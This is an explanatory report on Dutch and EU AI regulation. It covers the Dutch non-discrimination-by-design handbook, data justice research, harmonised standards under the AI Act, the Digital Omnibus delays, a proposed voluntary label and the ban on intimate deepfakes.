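1. **Defining the problem.** The city has to explain why it needs AI at all, which groups the model might affect and how many errors it will accept. An honest claimant whom the model flags faces an investigation, while a fraudster whom it misses costs the city money. The city must also decide what it means by fairness before it sees any results.

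2. **Collecting data.** Past fraud cases show where inspectors found fraud, which depends on where they looked. If they mostly visited a few neighbourhoods, the data will make those neighbourhoods look worse. The handbook names postcode as a possible proxy for ethnicity, meaning a variable that carries much of the same information.

3. **Preparing the data.** The team checks whether labels refer to a protected characteristic, directly or through a proxy, and whether there is a good reason to use them. Deleting the postcode may not be enough, because rent or the name of a child's school can reveal the neighbourhood too. The handbook warns that even two neutral databases can produce a strong bias once someone combines them.

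4. **Building the model.** The city compares several models and prefers the simplest one that performs well enough. It then tests for fairness. One measure in the handbook is "equalised odds", which requires a model to have the same error rates for each group. If the model flags 50 out of 1,000 honest claimants in one group and 150 out of 1,000 in another, it fails. An honest person in the second group is three times as likely to face an investigation.

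5. **Implementation.** The city tries the model on a limited but representative set of claims and adjusts it. People should know that an automated system is making decisions about them and be able to object, as Computable reported when the handbook came out.

6. **Evaluation.** Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, and the city should stop using it if serious faults appear.

For the fourth step, the city has to know which group each claimant belongs to, which again raises the problem of the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data. It also has to know who was honest, including among people it never investigated. It could check a random sample of claims, much as the handbook suggests sending some police patrols out at random to find offences that a model misses.

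The handbook warns that arrests are a poor measure of crime because they also reflect whom the police choose to stop. Yet its worked example of a predictive policing system measures success by the number of arrests and stops. The handbook describes its examples as illustrations, not best practice, but this one shows how easily a team can answer every question on the list and still build that bias into its system.

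### What a voluntary guide can achieve

The handbook acknowledges its limits. It covers the process before a decision, while a court looks at the decision afterwards. A team can therefore follow every step and still produce a discriminatory result, or skip steps without breaking the law. The handbook also does not list what is allowed, because discrimination law depends on the circumstances. Its main aim is to get lawyers, engineers and the people affected to discuss the right questions in time.

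Four months after the handbook was published, parliament adopted a motion, Van Baarle's *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s* (2021), asking the government to find out, one year after distributing the handbook, how well public bodies knew it and how far they applied it. A second motion, also titled *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s* (Van Baarle, 2022), proposed that the government promote the handbook among private companies as well.

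Auditdienst Rijk, the Dutch government's internal auditor, interviewed staff at eight public agencies for *Bekendheid, toepasbaarheid en toegevoegde waarde handreiking 'non-discriminatie by design'* (2023). Several interviewees knew the handbook on non-discrimination by design, but none used it explicitly to develop algorithms. Some agencies had built parts of it into their own rules. The sample is small and the findings are self-reported, but the pattern is plausible. Interviewees liked the practical examples and the division into legal, technical and organisational questions, but they found it unrealistic to work through the whole document for every algorithm and already had several other frameworks to follow.

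Part of the problem lay with the ministry. The Auditdienst Rijk found that nobody there was clearly responsible for the handbook, that the ministry had no plan for introducing it, and that the handbook gave no contact for questions. Making the handbook compulsory might not have helped. Agencies that had developed their own methods might have lost interest in them, and a duty to answer open questions can turn into box-ticking.

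A guide for project teams also cannot settle some choices. Interviewees wanted to know who decides which selection criteria are acceptable. That decision belongs to ministers and managers. According to *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022), a message to parliament from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute for technology assessment, politicians expect public agencies' algorithms never to discriminate, but the agencies cannot guarantee that.

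In the childcare case, better design could have removed nationality from the model and perhaps exposed unequal error rates. Parents would still have needed a fairer law and a court willing to protect them, because better design would not have changed the rule that they had to repay everything over small mistakes, or made officials listen to their protests.

### Data justice and the limits of individual rights

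Parents in the childcare scandal each had rights over their own data, but none could easily see that the authority was treating a whole group differently. Linnet Taylor's group at TILT studies this kind of problem as a matter of data justice. Taylor uses the term to mean fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated because of the data they produce. It includes privacy, the freedom not to use a technology, and the ability to challenge discrimination.

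According to TILT, Joan López Solano, Siddharth de Souza, Aaron Martin and Taylor applied this idea in *Governing data and AI for all* (2022), a study for the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. They compared existing and alternative models of data governance and asked which would be just and sustainable. They recommended judging each model by whether it strengthens public infrastructure and public goods, includes the people affected, allows people to contest decisions and hold someone accountable, and takes responsibility for effects outside the EU.

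The first of their two objections to relying on individual data rights concerns harm to groups. An insurer might use neighbourhood statistics to raise prices across a poor district. A resident who asks for her own file may find it accurate, but the unfairness lies in how the insurer treats the district, which no single file shows. Van der Sloot and colleagues similarly noted in the WODC study that profiling increasingly targets groups and that the damage may be hard to trace to any one person.

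The second part concerns corporate power. A company can respect everyone's data rights and still control a service the public depends on. In 2020, Apple and Google built a system for contact-tracing apps that helped protect privacy by keeping most data on users' phones. But the two companies also set the conditions under which health authorities could use the system, and the right to access or delete one's data gives nobody a say in those conditions.

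Defenders of the GDPR can reply that it does more than grant individual rights. It requires organisations to have a lawful purpose, collect no more data than they need and keep it secure, even if nobody complains. Supervisory authorities can investigate on their own initiative and impose fines, and associations can bring complaints on people's behalf. Van der Sloot and colleagues add that the law already applies when an insurer rejects an applicant because of a postcode, even if the insurer does not know the applicant's name. The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted some complaints about mass data collection from people who could not show personal harm. On this view, discrimination law and competition law should deal with the remaining problems, because data protection need not solve every problem of a digital society.

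This is a strong argument against stretching the GDPR to cover all collective harm, which would cause the overload that Purtova feared, but it is a weaker defence of the law as a whole. Competition law can limit a dominant company's conduct, but it does not give the residents of a district a say in how others use data about them. The study addresses that gap by arguing for public infrastructure and collective participation, though both are harder to enforce than a right that one person can take to court.

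There is little evidence that the study has been used. TILT reports that the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, took up data justice as a theme, and that the idea appears in the African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework. TILT credits both to Taylor's wider research project rather than to the study for the Parliament, and it names no EU law that followed from the study.

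## The EU AI Act: standards, labels and deepfakes

For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes some of the Dutch handbook's advice compulsory, such as checking training data for bias. But it leaves many details open, requiring training data to be "sufficiently representative", for example, without giving a figure or test. European standards bodies are writing the details, and TILT's Irene Kamara studies how such bodies work and what legal force their standards have. Other Tilburg researchers have studied deepfakes and AI systems below the high-risk level.

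### How a recruitment tool gets its CE mark

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants by their CVs must therefore meet the Act's requirements for providers of such systems. These include managing the program's risks and having a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the program, and people responsible for them.

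If only 4% of the CVs in the training data come from people over 55, the company cannot tell from the Act whether that is enough. Legislators left the requirements abstract on purpose, according to *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a paper on the Act's standards. EU product safety laws often work this way, stating what a product must achieve while industry experts write voluntary standards on how to achieve it.

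The Commission requested standards for the AI Act from CEN and CENELEC, two private non-profit organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as the Dutch NEN. Kamara (2025) described the procedure in a November lecture, *Harmonised Standards & Empirically Informed Regulation*. The organisations may refuse a request, but they must carry it out if they accept. The Commission observes the drafting without a vote. It then checks the finished standard against its request and, if the standard meets it, publishes the reference in the Official Journal.

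From that point, if the company follows the standard, it is presumed to comply, but only with the requirements that the standard covers. The authorities can still show that its tool falls short. The company may ignore the standard, but then it has to defend its own reading of "sufficiently representative".

The company carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among systems that are high-risk because of their use, rather than because they are part of a regulated product, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. The company then signs a declaration that its tool complies, enters it in an EU database and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. An employer who sees the mark knows that the company has declared the tool compliant, but not whether anyone else has tested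 it. The authorities can later investigate and order the company to correct or withdraw the tool.

The Act also eases the conflict between testing for ethnic bias and the GDPR's limits on sensitive data, which the Tilburg study of personal data noted. The company may use such data if they are strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias and no other data, such as synthetic data, would do. It must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The 2026 regulation extended this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other kinds of AI, but it does not require them to look for bias.

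### The Digital Omnibus and the late standards

The company does not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the Parliament and the Council postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This is a separate law from the same package as the proposed new definition of personal data. The legislators explained that the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities responsible for the Act.

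The main dates are now as follows, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for intimate deepfakes and child abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August |
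| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

If the company puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can also keep selling that version without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to release products early and put off improvements. However, recruitment software changes often, so many versions may not stay exempt for long.

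The Omnibus also stops most of the Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery, which includes many robots. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. RoboLaw also preferred to deal with each kind of machine separately, but the legislators said they wanted to avoid overlapping rules.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gave itself more time. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The delay does spare companies from having to comply before they know what the standards require. But job applicants have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protection and rely on the GDPR and discrimination law until then.

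Whether the extra time is enough depends on when the standards are ready. The Commission first asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. That October they adopted an "exceptional package of measures", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026.

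The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee thought this could undermine consensus. In a blog post for the AI Standards Hub, Adam Leon Smith described heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods and the rules on participation.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers quality management systems, so it would help the recruitment company organise its checks on data. The company would still lack a harmonised standard on the data themselves, because the other standards were still in development in October 2026. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by then. It instead points providers of those models to a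 code of practice, which does not create a presumption of compliance.

### Kamara on the legal force of standards

Kamara, an assistant professor at TILT, wrote *Standardizing Personal Data Protection* (2025). From 2020 to 2024 she was an invited member of NEN's committee on cybersecurity and privacy, and she contributed to a CEN agreement on how to evaluate security products. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC gave her their award for individual researchers. She therefore knows the committees at first hand but also has ties to the organisations she assesses.

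In her account, standards define the law's concepts, give companies and supervisors a common benchmark, and turn legal requirements into technical measures that an auditor can check. The GDPR, for instance, requires "appropriate" security. A security standard can translate this into specific controls, such as limits on who may open a file and a log of who did.

Her lecture drew lessons from cybersecurity, where companies have used standards for decades and EU laws now refer to them. One lesson is that an international standard may not match European law. The experts who write such standards do not aim to cover the duties in a particular EU law, and they may use different terms and a narrower scope. A recruitment company certified under an international AI standard could therefore still fail to meet the AI Act's requirements.

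The two fields also overlap in law. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The standards for that law are also late. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

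Kamara uses a dispute over copper pipe fittings to show that standards, though voluntary by definition, can be binding in practice. A German certification body, DVGW, introduced a 3,000-hour test and refused to certify fittings made by the company Fra.bo. DVGW argued that it was a private association and therefore not bound by the EU's rules on free movement of goods. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2012. German law presumed that certified fittings were compliant, and fittings without a certificate were very difficult to sell, so DVGW effectively decided who could enter the market.

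AI standards could acquire similar power. The recruitment company is legally free to choose its own method, but its customers may insist on the standard, and a small company may not be able to afford to prove that another method is just as good.

In *James Elliott*, a case about building material that had damaged a floor, the Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so it can interpret them. Two organisations later asked the Commission for copies of four toy safety standards. The Commission refused. Standards bodies hold copyright in such texts and usually charge for them. In 2024 the Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards, because people must be able to see the law.

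The Commission then began to grant access on request. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC sued the Commission to protect their texts and income, and the case was still pending when Kamara gave her lecture. If they win, someone rejected by the recruitment tool might have to pay to read an international standard that the provider relied on.

### Who should decide about fundamental rights

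Suppose a standard allowed a recruitment tool to reject qualified older applicants up to one and a half times as often as younger ones. That threshold would settle how much unequal treatment is acceptable, even though it looks technical. Critics argue that legislators and courts should make such decisions, not committees in which industry has the most staff and money.

Kamara shares much of this concern. She describes standards as an instrument developed by and for market players, and calls expertise and good practice "far from neutral contributions". She points to the lack of judicial review and notes that standards bodies are not liable when a flawed standard makes a product defective. She also asks whether the process is transparent and whether everyone affected has a voice in it.

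Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, raised similar concerns with the European Ombudsman in July 2025. IOI's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises the complaint. The standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the AI standards and do not publish minutes, and the Commission allegedly failed to ensure a balance of interests.

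In a decision of 25 November 2026, recorded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudswoman nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness, as her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The European Commission reviews the substance of each standard before publishing the reference, according to its *General FAQ*. Defenders of the system can point to this review, and it is a real safeguard. But it comes after the experts have made their choices, when rejecting a standard would mean more delay.

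Groups from outside industry also take part in the committees. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and the European Trade Union Confederation attends meetings of the AI committee. However, only representatives of the national standards bodies can vote to adopt a European standard that the Commission has requested. Kamara reported that the debate on reforming the system in late 2025 included proposals to give consumers, small companies and other groups a vote.

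A better defence is that the company would otherwise set its own threshold, probably in private. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if standards are missing or inadequate, but it would need much of the same expertise. It is therefore better to limit what standards decide than to do without them. A standard can specify how to measure the difference in rejection rates between older and younger applicants, but legislators and courts should decide how large a difference is acceptable. Staff at Dutch agencies similarly wanted someone with authority to decide which selection criteria they could use.

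### A label for systems below the high-risk level

Many AI systems do not have to go through this process. Dating apps, for example, are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even though an app may show people of one ethnic group to far fewer users than people of other groups.

In *Regulating AI. A label to complete the proposed Act on Artificial Intelligence*, Stuurman and Lachaud (2022) argued that by concentrating on high-risk systems, the Commission's 2021 draft left many others almost without AI-specific rules, although some could seriously affect fundamental rights. To fill this gap, they discussed a voluntary label for medium- and low-risk systems. The Commission had already suggested a voluntary label in its 2020 white paper on AI.

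A voluntary label could help users choose between dating apps, and it would cost companies less than the full high-risk procedure. If companies awarded it to themselves, it would be little more than a promise. Independent checks would be more convincing, but small companies might not pay for them. In either case, the companies with the worst systems would be the least likely to apply, so the label cannot replace rules where the harm is serious.

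The adopted Act has no such label. Instead, it encourages voluntary codes of conduct under which providers can apply some of the high-risk requirements to other systems. A code may lead a company to test its dating app more carefully, but users may not know. The Act also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and it restricts some general-purpose models that the 2021 draft did not address. These additions narrow the gap that Stuurman and Lachaud described, but they do not cover the dating app's ranking system.

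### Deepfakes, from labels to a ban

Bart van der Sloot, who worked on both the handbook and the study of personal data, wants a more forceful legal response to generative AI. Tilburg University's *TILT news* announced his book *Regulating the Synthetic Society* in March 2024 under the heading "Disruptive AI calls for a disruptive legal response". In it, he asks how regulation can reduce the technology's dangers while leaving room for its benefits. An earlier TILT study for the justice ministry's research centre, published in January 2022, found that deepfakes could have a very large impact on society and the rule of law.

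The AI Act relies mainly on transparency. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. A company or professional who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is one. For clearly artistic or satirical work, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough.

Disclosure helps when the harm comes from deception. Voters who know a video of a candidate is artificial are less likely to treat it as evidence. But a fake nude picture can humiliate the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake. The duty to disclose also does not cover people who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes.

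The Omnibus goes further and, since 2 December 2026, has banned the marketing of AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A generator that undresses anyone whose photo a user uploads is therefore illegal, but a provider may market one that reliably blocks such requests if it also responds when users find a way around the safeguards. A parallel ban applies to child sexual abuse material.

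This stronger rule is of the general kind that van der Sloot called for. Legislators justified it by citing the spread of "nudification" apps, which explains the change without any influence from Tilburg.

Bans raise harder questions about free speech than labels do. Providers who fear a fine may also block lawful pictures, such as nude art or medical images. The legislators acknowledged that the new ban interferes with freedom of expression and tried to keep it narrow. It does not cover cartoons or pictures made with the person's explicit consent, and it allows some medical use. Realistic pictures are also outside the ban if they show no intimate parts or sexual activity.

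The ban on intimate deepfakes is easier to defend than a ban on political ones would be. An intimate deepfake causes harm whether or not anyone believes it, and prohibiting it restricts public debate very little. A fake video of a politician can be satire on one website and deception on another, so a general ban would also prohibit legitimate criticism. Disclosure is probably the better rule for political deepfakes, even though people who intend to deceive will try to avoid it.

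### AI4POL and the evaluation of the rules

Tilburg University coordinates AI4POL, a research project that examines, among other questions, whether European rules on AI protect people in practice. The EU is funding it with 3 million euros from Horizon Europe, according to the Centre for Competition Policy's *Artificial intelligence for AI policy* (2025). The other partners include the Technical University of Munich and the University of East Anglia.

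The project concentrates on consumer protection and finance. Its researchers want to know, for example, whether people understand the information they receive when they sign a contract online or simply click "okay". They also plan to develop AI tools that help regulators monitor the effects of their rules, and a method for assessing the risks that AI research in autocratic states poses to Europe. The advisory board includes the Dutch competition authority, consumer organisations and companies. This could help the researchers reach the people who apply the rules, though some board members have a stake in the project's findings.

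AI4POL deals with laws that TILT studies, but it is not a TILT project. Jens Prüfer, the director of TILEC, leads it. Both the project's announcement and Univers' *Large-scale study on the effectiveness of European AI legislation* mention TILEC and the university but not TILT. TILT staff who also belong to TILEC may contribute, but TILT itself has no documented role.
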